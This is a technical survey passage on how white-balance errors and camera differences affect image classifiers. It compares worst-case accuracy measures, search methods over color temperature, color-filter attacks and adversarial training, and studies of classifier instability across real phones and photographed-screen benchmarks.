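Measuring accuracy only on the rendering with the highest loss can overstate worst-case accuracy, because a network can have a higher loss on a rendering it classifies correctly than on one it gets wrong. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 in one rendering and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The answer is right, but the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 1.20. In a bluer rendering, the network gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. A test of worst-case accuracy should therefore check every rendering for mistakes.

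### Grid search over color temperature

Color temperature is a single parameter, so a search can test a series of values. Spacing them evenly in mired makes sense because equal steps in mired produce roughly equal visible changes. Nine settings spaced this way from 7500 to 2850 K are 27 mired apart, so every setting in the range is within 14 mired of a tested one. Nine settings spaced evenly in kelvin would leave a gap of 59 mired at the 2850 K end and 11 at the 7500 K end. The emulator's own five settings leave gaps of up to 88 mired, and a search over them would miss any harmful setting in between.

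If the loss changes by at most $c$ per mired, the highest loss on the nine-point grid is within $14c$ of the true maximum. We don't know $c$ in advance, but repeating the search on a finer grid shows whether accuracy falls further. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that, for rotated and shifted images, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly.

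The emulator stores matrices for five color temperatures, so a finer grid needs more matrices. Interpolating between two neighboring matrices is easy, but it gives the same result as blending the two finished pictures. This blend is probably accurate across a gap of 28 mired and less accurate across 88. Rendering the emulator's raw photographs at more color temperatures would be better.

The loss may rise steadily as the cast gets stronger. The maximum would then always be at one end of the range, and two renderings, one at each end, would be enough to find it. Plotting the loss against mired for a few hundred photographs would show whether this happens.

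Almost all of the search's computation goes into running the network on every rendering. Applying one matrix of 27 numbers to a 224×224 picture takes about 1.4 million multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for one run of ResNet-50. Storing nine of these matrices takes about a kilobyte per photograph, or a gigabyte for a million ImageNet pictures. The training program can therefore create the renderings as it needs them instead of storing a dataset ten times the size of ImageNet.

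An ordinary training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. A search over $N$ renderings needs $N$ forward passes but only one backward pass. If forward and backward passes take equally long, training takes $(N+1)/2$ times as long as usual.

| Search | Renderings per picture | Training time, relative to ordinary training |
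|---|---|---|
| Nine color temperatures | 9 | 5 |
| Nine color temperatures with five tints each | 45 | 23 |
| Ten random rotations and shifts | 10 | 5.5 |
| Full grid of rotations and shifts | 775 | 388 |

The last two rows are based on *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. Their grid of 31 rotations and five shifts along each axis was practical for testing but far too slow for training, so they trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which took roughly six times as long as ordinary training. With color temperature alone, a full grid takes slightly less computation than their approximation.

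Most research on adversarial attacks uses gradients instead of grids. Starting from a random setting, a gradient search repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\Theta}\!\left(\theta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and clipping keeps the result within the range. Engstrom and colleagues found that this method did not reliably find the worst rotations and shifts. The loss had many local peaks, and the search got stuck on them. A grid cannot get stuck, and it requires only the network's outputs, so it also works on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

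Gradients become necessary when there are many parameters. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) compare how many renderings grid and gradient searches need over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. A grid with $G$ values for each of $d$ parameters needs $G^d$ renderings, while a gradient search needs about $d$ times the number of steps times the number of starting points. With the ten steps and five starting points they used, a gradient search needs 50 renderings for one parameter, 100 for two and 250 for five, compared with 9, 81 and 59,049 for a grid with nine values per parameter.

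### What an average hides

Training with emulated white-balance errors brought AlexNet to 88.9% accuracy on ten renderings of each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, which leaves 11,100 mistakes. The worst-case accuracy depends on how those mistakes are distributed over the pictures.

| Distribution of the 11,100 mistakes | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| All ten renderings of 1,110 pictures | 88.9% |
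| The four clearly blue renderings of 2,775 pictures | about 72% |
| At random, with the same chance of a mistake in every rendering | about 31% |
| One mistake in 8,900 pictures and two in the other 1,100 | 0% |

In general, with $K$ renderings per picture and an average-case accuracy of $a$,

$$\max\big(0,\; 1-K(1-a)\big) \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; a.$$

With ten renderings, worst-case accuracy is certain to be above zero only if the average exceeds 90%. A network with a higher average may also have a lower worst-case accuracy. AlexNet averaged 87.2% when trained with RGB jitter, less than when trained with emulated white-balance errors, but its worst-case accuracy could still be higher if its mistakes were concentrated in fewer pictures.

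Afifi and Brown's tests already produced all the predictions needed to settle this. If they saved those predictions, they would only have to count the pictures that each network labeled correctly in all ten renderings.

Accuracy can be much lower under the most harmful rotations and shifts than under random ones. Engstrom and colleagues report that small random transformations lowered the accuracy of standard networks by up to 30%, while those chosen by grid search lowered it from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The gap may be smaller for white-balance errors, since a single color parameter offers fewer ways to cause a mistake than three spatial ones.

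Some users need a third measure, the accuracy at the single worst setting:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\big[f_w(T_\theta(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

This search applies the same white-balance error to every photograph, as would happen with a fixed camera above a conveyor belt. The resulting accuracy is never lower than worst-case accuracy, which uses the worst setting for each photograph separately. Volpi and Murino (2019) ran a search of this kind in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*. They searched for the combinations of image transformations on which a network performed worst and added them to its training.

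### Random augmentation compared with worst-case training

No one appears to have published a test of worst-case training over color temperature, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of image change. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) lists Afifi and Brown's color-temperature changes among the known types of adversarial perturbation, but Afifi and Brown rendered every picture at fixed settings and did not search for the most harmful one. Afifi points out that his remedies require no change to how a network is trained. Worst-case training does require one.

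Worst-of-$k$ training lies between random augmentation and a full search. It draws $k$ settings at random and trains on the one with the highest loss. With $k = 1$ it is random augmentation, and as $k$ grows it approaches the full search. Suppose that a network fails on a photograph only within an interval of 27.2 mired, one eighth of the range. A random draw falls in that interval 12.5% of the time, and at least one of ten draws does so 74% of the time:

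$$1-(1-0.125)^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

The nine-point grid always has a setting in the interval. Worst-of-$k$ is useful for larger sets, but for color temperature alone the grid needs less computation and is more thorough.

Searching for the most harmful transformation during training helped with rotations and shifts. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet test, a standard network trained with random transformations reached 34% accuracy against the strongest attack, while their best model reached 56%. The search may not account for the whole gain, because they also tried taking a majority vote over predictions for several random transformations of each test image. The same vote would be easy to try with several white-balance settings.

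Hsiung and colleagues compared random changes with changes found by search more directly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. For the tests, they used a search to choose the size and order of the five changes.

| Training | Original pictures | After a search over the five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 29.9% |
| Random changes | 85.4% | 47.5% |
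| Worst-case changes | 83.4% | 67.8% |

Both altered training methods also included small adversarial changes to individual pixels, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy on original pictures. Training on worst-case color changes gave accuracy 20.3 points higher under attack than training on random ones, but 2.0 points lower on the originals. However, the random changes were made only once, before training began. Making new ones in every pass would have been a stronger baseline.

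*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) reports the most encouraging result, from a test on real photographs. Networks were trained on CIFAR-100 plus 100 computer-rendered images, whose lighting was either random or adversarial, meaning chosen to cause mistakes. On the real photographs, the networks averaged 40.4% accuracy after training with random lighting and 65.8% after training with adversarial lighting. Without rendered images they reached only 4.6%. So worst cases from a simulator can be better training data for real pictures than random ones. But these networks learned to handle shadows and highlights on objects, whereas a white-balance error recolors the whole photograph.

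For white balance there is a serious argument against taking the maximum: it ignores how common each error is. In a daylight scene, the 2850 K setting will often be the most harmful one, so worst-case training would use it again and again. Yet in the phone test described earlier, at most 2% of photographs had an error that large. A network could become better at handling strong blue casts while losing accuracy on the nearly neutral pictures that make up most of its work. One remedy is to narrow $\Theta$, for example to 50 mired on either side of the correct setting. Another is to keep the loss on the original and add a penalty for the largest change in the network's output:

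$$L\big(f_w(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\, D\big(f_w(x),\, f_w(T_\theta(x))\big).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to ordinary accuracy. Hsiung and colleagues tried a version of this formula for their combined changes, but the plain maximum gave better accuracy under attack.

### Adversarial Color Filter

The closest tested relative of a white-balance search changes the color curves of a photograph, much as a person might in Photoshop. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, call it Adversarial Color Filter. It divides the brightness range of each color channel into $K$ equal pieces and gives each piece a positive parameter $a_k$. A value $v$ between 0 and 1 that falls in piece $k$ becomes

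$$F(v) = \frac{1}{S}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} a_i + \big(Kv-(k-1)\big)\,a_k\right], \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i, \qquad \frac{1}{K} \le a_i \le \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The curve consists of straight segments, and segment $k$ has slope $K a_k / S$. If all parameters equal $1/K$, the picture stays the same. A larger $\varepsilon$ allows stronger changes, and a larger $K$ allows finer ones.

Some of these curves resemble white-balance errors. With four pieces and parameters in the ratio 1:1:1:2, the first three segments have a slope of 0.8 and the last has a slope of 1.6. Applied to the red channel, this curve multiplies every value up to 0.75 by 0.8, close to the factor of 0.81 for a daylight scene rendered with tungsten gains in a power-law camera. But every curve maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so pure white stays white, whereas a real white-balance error can tint it. The filter can also produce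 many color changes that no white-balance setting would cause.

Zhao, Liu and Larson attacked Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 photographs. The search had 192 parameters, 64 pieces for each color channel, which was too many for a grid. A gradient search with $\varepsilon = 16$ succeeded on 88.7% of the photographs. Random search with the same bound was much less effective, even with ten times as many attempts. Three other modern networks misclassified only 30% to 36% of the altered photographs, which suggests that the most harmful color change differs from network to network. If the same is true of white balance, training should search for harmful settings using the network being trained instead of reusing settings found for another.

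Color changes found by search again lowered accuracy far more than ordinary ones. Two popular Instagram styles lowered it from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When the search picked harmful filters that kept the picture close to one of these styles, accuracy fell below 9%.

Zhao, Liu and Larson ran worst-case training on CIFAR-10 with 64 pieces and $\varepsilon = 8$. They compared it with pixel-norm training, the most common form of adversarial training, which allows every pixel value to change independently by a small amount. The table gives accuracy on original pictures and under four attacks.

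| Training | Original pictures | Small pixel changes | Adversarial Color Filter | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| Pixel-norm | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| Color-filter | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% |

Color-filter training raised accuracy under the color-filter attack from 7.1% to 54.0%, but lowered accuracy on original pictures by 8.4 points. It also helped greatly against ColorFool, which randomly shifts the colors of whole regions until the network makes a mistake. It did little against ReColorAdv, whose changes are more local. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced ReColorAdv, also reports that training against one type of change protects less well against others. Robustness to one set of color changes is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another, including the color differences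 between cameras.

A search over color temperature has one or two parameters instead of 192, so worst-case accuracy should be considerably easier to raise. But the number of parameters is only a rough guide. *Don't Look into the Sun* (2023) describes an effective attack whose only parameter is a brightness threshold. The attack inverts pixel values above the threshold, which changes an image far more drastically than a color cast does.

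### Sets without a simple formula

Worst-case accuracy means little if the set of allowed changes has no clear limit. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used a neural network that colors black-and-white pictures to search for colorings that made a classifier choose a particular wrong class. They succeeded more than 99% of the time on three ImageNet networks. In one example, a road turned from gray to blue and the classifier labeled the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish. Worst-case accuracy over such a set is close to zero for almost any network, and it doesn't show how the network would handle a wrong white-balance setting.

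Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, found a way to set a limit when no formula describes the change. They trained a generative network $g$ on pairs of pictures that differ in the relevant way. The network takes a picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and produces an altered picture. The perturbation set consists of everything it can produce while $z$ stays small:

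$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

They then search for the worst $z$. One of their sets came from real photographs of rooms under many lighting conditions, so it includes changes in shadows and highlights that no white-balance setting can produce. For white balance, the emulator already offers something similar, since it learned its color changes from examples. Its parameter also has the advantage of being a camera setting, whereas the numbers in $z$ have no fixed meaning.

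Colored light can also mislead face recognition systems, as Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*.

### Whether pixel-norm training is a substitute

Networks with pixel-norm training are widely available, but the usual limits are much too small for color casts. On CIFAR-10, the standard limit is a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the earlier example, tungsten gains changed a gray patch from 170 in every channel to (137, 170, 221), a change of 51 in blue. If log gains are proportional to mired and the camera uses a power-law curve, a limit of 8 allows a blue cast of only about 29 mired on this patch. The limit of 4 that Hsiung and colleagues used for ImageNet allows about 15.

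Pixel-norm training seems to make networks more dependent on color, so it is unlikely to help indirectly by reducing that dependence. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) replaced every pixel in each picture with the picture's average color, leaving no shapes or textures. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a standard network classified 8.0% of these single-color pictures correctly, while networks with pixel-norm training classified between 15.6% and 17.6% correctly. The difference was tiny on ImageNet, where ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.26% to at most 0.43%.

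Carletti and colleagues also added colored borders to photographs. A border five pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture, but it lowered accuracy more than twice as much in networks with pixel-norm training as in standard networks. The drop also varied more with the border's color. They suggest that pixel-norm training reduces a network's effective capacity, so the network relies on simple features such as color. This evidence is indirect because a color cast, unlike a border, changes the colors of the object itself.

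Pixel-norm training also mostly reduced robustness in tests that do change the object's colors. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted six kinds of natural change, including reduced saturation, until each lowered a standard network's accuracy by 10%. Pixel-norm training generally made the drop larger. In the color-filter experiment, it lowered accuracy under ColorFool from 7.4% to 0.7%.

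ReColorAdv is the exception, as pixel-norm training raised accuracy under this attack from 0.2% to 20.1% in the same experiment. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports higher accuracies of 56.3% for a network trained with a limit on each pixel's change and 33.7% for one trained with a limit on the total change. But ReColorAdv also limits how much each pixel may change, so its images are closer to what these networks trained on than images with a strong color cast are.

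Hsiung and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with the most harmful hue shift that a gradient search could find. The last column gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Training | Original pictures | Worst hue shift found | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 50.9% | 67% |
| Pixel-norm | 62.4% | 38.1% | 61% |
| Pixel-norm, faster version | 53.8% | 27.8% | 52% |
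| Worst-case, hue and five other changes | 60.0% | 51.0% | 85% |

Pixel-norm training made the network perform worse on both kinds of picture. The search could rotate hues all the way around the color wheel, which is far more than a white-balance error does, so the test is harsher than a white-balance test. The test also differs in kind, because hue shifts leave gray objects gray, while white-balance errors tint them.

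The last row also shows a risk of worst-case training. Under the worst hue shift, the network kept 85% of its accuracy but was only 0.1 points more accurate than the standard network, and it was 16.1 points less accurate on original pictures. Most of that loss seems to come from the pixel changes in its training set, since pixel-norm training alone lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Training against white balance alone would avoid this part of the loss. It might still lower accuracy somewhat, as color-filter training did on CIFAR-10 without any pixel changes, and a wider range of color temperatures would probably lower it more.

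## How far a classifier's answers change from one real camera to another

All the color changes discussed so far were made in software, usually to a single original. Real cameras differ in lens, sensor and ISP at once. To measure the effect of those differences, researchers photograph the same thing with several cameras and run one classifier on all the pictures.

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) compared a classifier's answers on photographs from five phones: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola. They collected 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. They showed the pictures one at a time on a monitor in a room with light-blocking curtains, and apps on the phones photographed each one from five angles. MobileNetV2, a small network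 trained on ImageNet, then classified the photographs. The researchers checked its answers by hand because ImageNet's classes overlap. For example, they accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but the model labeled 14% to 17% of the pictures correctly on at least one phone and incorrectly on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share the model's instability.

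### Why equal accuracy can hide instability

Let $x_{i,k}$ now be the photograph of scene $i$ from camera $k$. In the notation used earlier for worst-case accuracy,

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_k\,[f(x_{i,k})=y_i] \;-\; \min_k\,[f(x_{i,k})=y_i]\Big).$$

The first term counts the scenes that the model gets right from at least one camera. The second counts those it gets right from every camera, which is worst-case accuracy computed over cameras instead of renderings. A scene that the model gets wrong from every camera adds nothing to either term, even if the wrong labels differ between cameras.

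Accuracy measures how many pictures a model gets right on each phone, but not whether they are the same pictures. Suppose a model gets six of ten pictures right on each of two phones, so its accuracy is 60% on both. If it gets the same six right, instability is zero. If only two of the six are the same, eight of the ten pictures switch between right and wrong from one phone to the other, and instability is 80%.

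We can use the formula to estimate worst-case accuracy across the five phones if we take instability as 15% and assume that the instability and accuracy figures cover the same photographs. The model was right on 64% of pictures from the best phone, so it recognized at least 64% from at least one phone, and worst-case accuracy was at least 64 − 15 = 49%. It was at most 59%, the accuracy on the worst phone. Of the pictures that the model recognized from at least one phone, it therefore got between 20% and 23% wrong from at least one other.

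Most mistakes still occurred on all five phones. If each phone independently had a 62% chance of a correct answer, instability would be about 90%. The content of the picture evidently affects whether the answer is correct much more than the phone does.

As with worst-case accuracy, the number of versions matters, so a figure for five phones is not directly comparable with one for two.

Some instability is unrelated to the camera model. In one example, a Galaxy S10 took two photographs about a second apart without anyone touching it. MobileNetV2 labeled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle", although they looked identical. Repeated photographs from one phone gave much lower instability than photographs from different phones, so random noise explains only part of the instability between phones.

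The network's confidence was low for most of its unstable answers, and almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Many of these pictures probably fall near the boundary between two classes, where almost any small change could switch the answer. For a smaller group, though, confidence was very high on one phone's picture and low on another's.

### Which part of the phone changes the answer

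Cidon and colleagues next tried to isolate the steps that follow the sensor. They converted the raw files from the iPhone and the Samsung with ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, which stood in for two ISPs. They also saved pictures at different JPEG qualities and in different file formats. To test the phones' processors and operating systems, they used five other phones to run the same network on the same stored pictures.

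| What varied | Versions of each picture | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5 | 59% to 64% | 14% to 17% |
| Software ISP | 2 | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | | 0.6% |

Two software ISPs produced almost as much instability as five phones. With only two versions, we can also work out how many answers changed in each direction. Let $p$ be the share of pictures that the network got right only with ImageMagick and $q$ the share it got right only with Photoshop. Their difference is the gap in accuracy and their sum is the instability:

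$$p - q = 4.8\%, \qquad p + q = 14.1\%, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 9.5\%,\quad q \approx 4.7\%.$$

Changing from ImageMagick to Photoshop thus broke about 9.5% of the answers and repaired about 4.7%. Accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

Compression barely affects a picture's overall color, but the JPEG test still changed 7.6% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while accuracy varied by only half a point. Instability about half as large as that between two ISPs can therefore arise without any color cast. The percentages in the table can't be added together, because the answers for the same borderline images probably change under several tests.

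The processor and operating system had almost no effect. The 0.6% came from two phones, a Huawei and a Xiaomi, that decoded JPEG files slightly differently from the other three. With PNG files, all five phones gave the same answers.

The comparison of software ISPs does not show how much of the 14.1% comes from white balance, because ImageMagick and Photoshop can also differ in color matrix, tone curve, noise reduction and sharpening. The comparison also does not show that ISPs cause most of the instability between phones. When Cidon and colleagues converted both phones' raw files with ImageMagick alone, instability fell by only 11.5% of its original value.

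The result does matter for Afifi and Brown's raw-rendered test, which used only Adobe's converter. If changing the converter can alter one answer in seven, good results on that test may not carry over to a phone.

### Training on one phone and testing on another

MobileNetV2 had been trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come from many cameras. A model trained on pictures from only one phone may do much worse on pictures from another. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) measured this for nine phones, three each from Samsung, LG and Google, with release dates at least two years apart within each brand. They were interested in federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without sending their pictures to a server.

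In one experiment, researchers mounted each of nine phones on a tripod in a dark room and photographed a monitor showing pictures from 12 ImageNet classes, including Chihuahua, ambulance and French loaf. They trained a separate model on each phone's photos and tested it on photos from all nine. Each model was most accurate on photos from the phone it was trained on. On photos from other phones, accuracy was between 1.0% and 50.7% lower, and 19.4% lower on average.

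These percentages appear to be relative to the original accuracy, because Kim and colleagues elsewhere call a rise from 61.17% to 64.71% a 5.8% improvement. If so, the average loss would reduce an accuracy of 80% to about 64%.

The loss often depended on the direction of the move:

| Phone A | Phone B | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | Pixel 5 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
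| LG Velvet | Galaxy S9 | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Nexus 5X | LG G7 | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Pixel 5 | LG G7 | 20.0% | 32.7% |
| Galaxy S22 | Galaxy S9 | 21.9% | 50.7% |

The color difference between two cameras is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully predict these losses, which also depend on what the model learned from the first phone. Models trained on other phones lost the most on the Galaxy S22 (33.6% on average) and the least on the LG G7 (13.3%).

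Phones from the same maker were not reliably similar. The published losses average 20.1% for moves within a brand and 19.2% for moves between brands. Without the S22, the averages are 15.0% and 17.2%, only a small advantage for staying with one maker.

The loss of accuracy was smaller when Kim and colleagues trained on all nine phones in proportion to their market shares. Accuracy on the seven less common phones was then 3.2% to 16.9% below that on the two most common, the Galaxy S6 and S9. The S22 did worst even though it was the third most common. Leaving a phone out of training lowered accuracy on that phone for the S9, but raised it for the S6, the Nexus 5X and the LG G4.

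The two phone studies seem to disagree about accuracy, perhaps because their training pictures differed in variety. The accuracy of a network trained on web photographs varied by 5 percentage points across five phones, while a network trained on pictures from a single phone lost an average of 19.4% of its accuracy on another. The 19.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but may be realistic for one trained on pictures from a single inspection camera or microscope.

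Losses were larger with raw images. When Kim and colleagues trained on raw data from one phone and tested on raw data from another, the average loss ranged from 31.7% to 56.4%, depending on the phone they tested, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% for finished photographs. This makes sense, since white balance and the color matrix remove much of the difference between sensors. ISPs add differences of their own, but in this test they made the phones' pictures more alike overall.

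### Omitting a step and changing a step

To find out which parts of the ISP matter most, Kim and colleagues built a baseline pipeline with six steps: noise reduction, filling in missing colors, white balance, conversion to a standard color space, a tone curve and compression. They trained a model on its output. Then, for the test pictures, they changed one step at a time, either leaving it out or using a different algorithm.

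Omitting white balance and omitting the tone step had the largest effects, reducing accuracy by 56.0% and 49.2% respectively. Both losses are larger than those in most of the raw-data tests, where the model had learned from raw images. Here it had seen only processed images.

But no working camera omits either step. With the standard encoding and no white balance, the white daylight patch from the earlier example comes out as (124, 170, 149), a clear green, instead of (170, 170, 170). The angular error is about 15 degrees, whereas the Samsung S25 Ultra departed from a neutral estimate by an average of 2.8 to 4.2 degrees. Without the tone curve, a mid-gray surface that reflects 18% of the light would have a value of 46 instead of 118, so most of the picture would be very dark.

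Replacing one white-balance algorithm with another is a much better model of the difference between two cameras. The baseline used gray-world, and the replacement was white-patch, which takes the brightest values in each channel as the color of the light. Kim and colleagues show the result of this swap only in a plot. They write that omitting or modifying the color and tone steps caused significant declines on every phone, but they do not give a figure for the swap alone.

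The 56.0% figure therefore does not estimate how much white-balance differences between phones affect a classifier. The closest stated number is the gap of 4.8 percentage points between ImageMagick and Photoshop, but that comparison changed every step at once. Both white-balance algorithms in the swap are also simple and can make large errors, so replacing one modern learned estimator with another would probably have a smaller effect.

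The tone result matters to the central question because making a model insensitive to channel gains would not necessarily prepare it for a different tone curve. Kim and colleagues also tested a milder tone change by adding tone equalization, which redistributes brightness, to the standard curve.

### Traces of the camera in an encoder's output

Many current systems use a pretrained encoder instead of training a network from scratch. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system compares or classifies these embeddings. If an embedding also records which camera took the picture, that information can interfere with recognizing the picture's content.

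In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for traces of how an image was taken and processed. They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera metadata and trained a linear classifier to predict the camera's maker from the embedding alone. They masked the central 95% of each picture and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate, because people may use different cameras for different subjects.

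Guessing among nine makers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was more than 20% accurate with every CLIP-type encoder and more than 30% accurate with some. It stayed below 20% with some encoders trained on labeled ImageNet pictures and never passed 30% with a self-supervised encoder. These accuracies are low for identifying a camera, but the classifier received only the edges of the picture.

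The type of camera also affected which whole pictures an encoder treated as similar. For one CLIP encoder, 70.0% of a picture's ten nearest neighbors came from the same type of camera (smartphone or conventional), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. This test did not mask the pictures, so differences in what people photograph with smartphones and conventional cameras may account for some of the gap.

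To remove differences in subject, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They took both pictures from the same angle, without flash, and with automatic white balance and exposure. Most of the phones dated from 2018 or later, and the cameras from 2014 or earlier.

They then used each picture as a query to search for the picture of the same scene from the other type of camera. The score was the share of queries for which that picture ranked first. In one version of the test, all the wrong pictures also came from the other type of camera. In the harder version, they came from the same type as the query. For example, a phone picture of a mug had to match an old camera's picture of that mug more closely than phone pictures of other objects.

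Every encoder did worse in the harder version, and CLIP-type encoders lost the most. A score that was almost perfect in the easier version could fall below 0.85. At that score, for more than 15% of queries, the encoder rated a photo of a different scene from the same type of camera as more similar to the query than a photo of the same scene from the other type.

These pairs are valuable because they show real objects under the cameras' own automatic white balance, but they don't establish that white balance caused the confusion. A phone from 2019 and a compact camera from 2008 also differ in sharpness, noise, contrast and depth of field, and an encoder could use any of these. In addition, the test measures similarity between embeddings, and a classifier trained on those embeddings could learn to ignore differences between cameras.

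A second experiment suggests that such traces are most harmful when they differ between classes in the training set. Ramos and colleagues gave ImageNet pictures different JPEG settings and classified each test picture by its nearest neighbors in the training set. Using one setting for all the training pictures and another for the test picture lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more for some encoders when training pictures from the wrong classes had the test picture's setting and those from the right class had a different one. Cameras could have a similar effect. If a clinic photographs healthy skin with a phone and suspicious moles with a specialist camera, a model might partly learn to recognize the camera, and fail when someone photographs a suspicious mole with a phone.

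CLIP-type encoders may retain more of these traces because they are usually trained with little augmentation. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-type encoder with and without color jitter, random conversion to grayscale and blur. Augmentation made JPEG quality and other processing much harder to infer from the embedding. It affected camera traces less strongly and less consistently, so random color changes probably do not remove all the differences between cameras. A lack of augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another CLIP-type encoder, retained less information about JPEG compression even without augmentation.

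### Photographing screens and prints

Both phone studies photographed pictures on a monitor, which lets researchers reuse labeled collections and show every camera the same thing. Larger benchmarks use the same approach to study camera settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures on a screen. The researchers switched the room lights on and off and varied the ISO (sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture.

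ImageNet-ES mainly tests how light and exposure affect classifiers. Baek and colleagues do not list white balance among the settings they controlled. With a fixed white balance, a change in the color of the light would appear as a color cast, while automatic white balance is meant to remove that cast. In either case, the dataset does not pair correct and incorrect white balance for the same exposure, so its accuracy losses are not estimates of how much white-balance errors reduce accuracy.

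A standard ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. It averaged 50.2% over the manual settings and reached 80.1% with the best setting. DINOv2-g, a much larger model, reached 84.3% with automatic exposure.

Baek and colleagues also used ImageNet-ES to compare digital augmentation with training on photographs from a real camera. Their starting ResNet-50 scored 49.6% on the ImageNet-ES test photographs. Color jitter and two other simple digital changes raised this to 50.4%. Adding two stronger augmentation methods lowered it to 49.1%, although they helped considerably on a benchmark of digital image damage. Replacing half of the training pictures with camera photographs, without digital color changes, gave 55.8%. Digital augmentation therefore did little to make the model robust to real exposure changes. The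 camera photographs for training and testing came from the same studio, however, so this gain has the same weakness as one measured on the emulator that produced the training images.

Room lighting affects a picture on a screen less than it affects a real object, because the screen emits its own light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which consists of photographs of 1,000 pictures printed on A4 plastic banners, taken under six lighting conditions and again with varying ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The paper also introduced Lens, which takes photographs at several exposure settings and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. Across 12 models, average accuracy was 34.2% with automatic exposure and 59.8% with Lens.

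Some of that difficulty comes from how the pictures are printed and framed. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) rephotographed 20 randomly chosen pictures from the 1,000 in four ways. They used the same exposure settings each time, with a 5600 K studio light at five intensities. The table gives average accuracy over 12 model configurations.

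| Print and framing | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Small print, 28 mm focal length | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, 70 mm focal length | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Larger print, 28 mm focal length | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Larger print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Original ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% |

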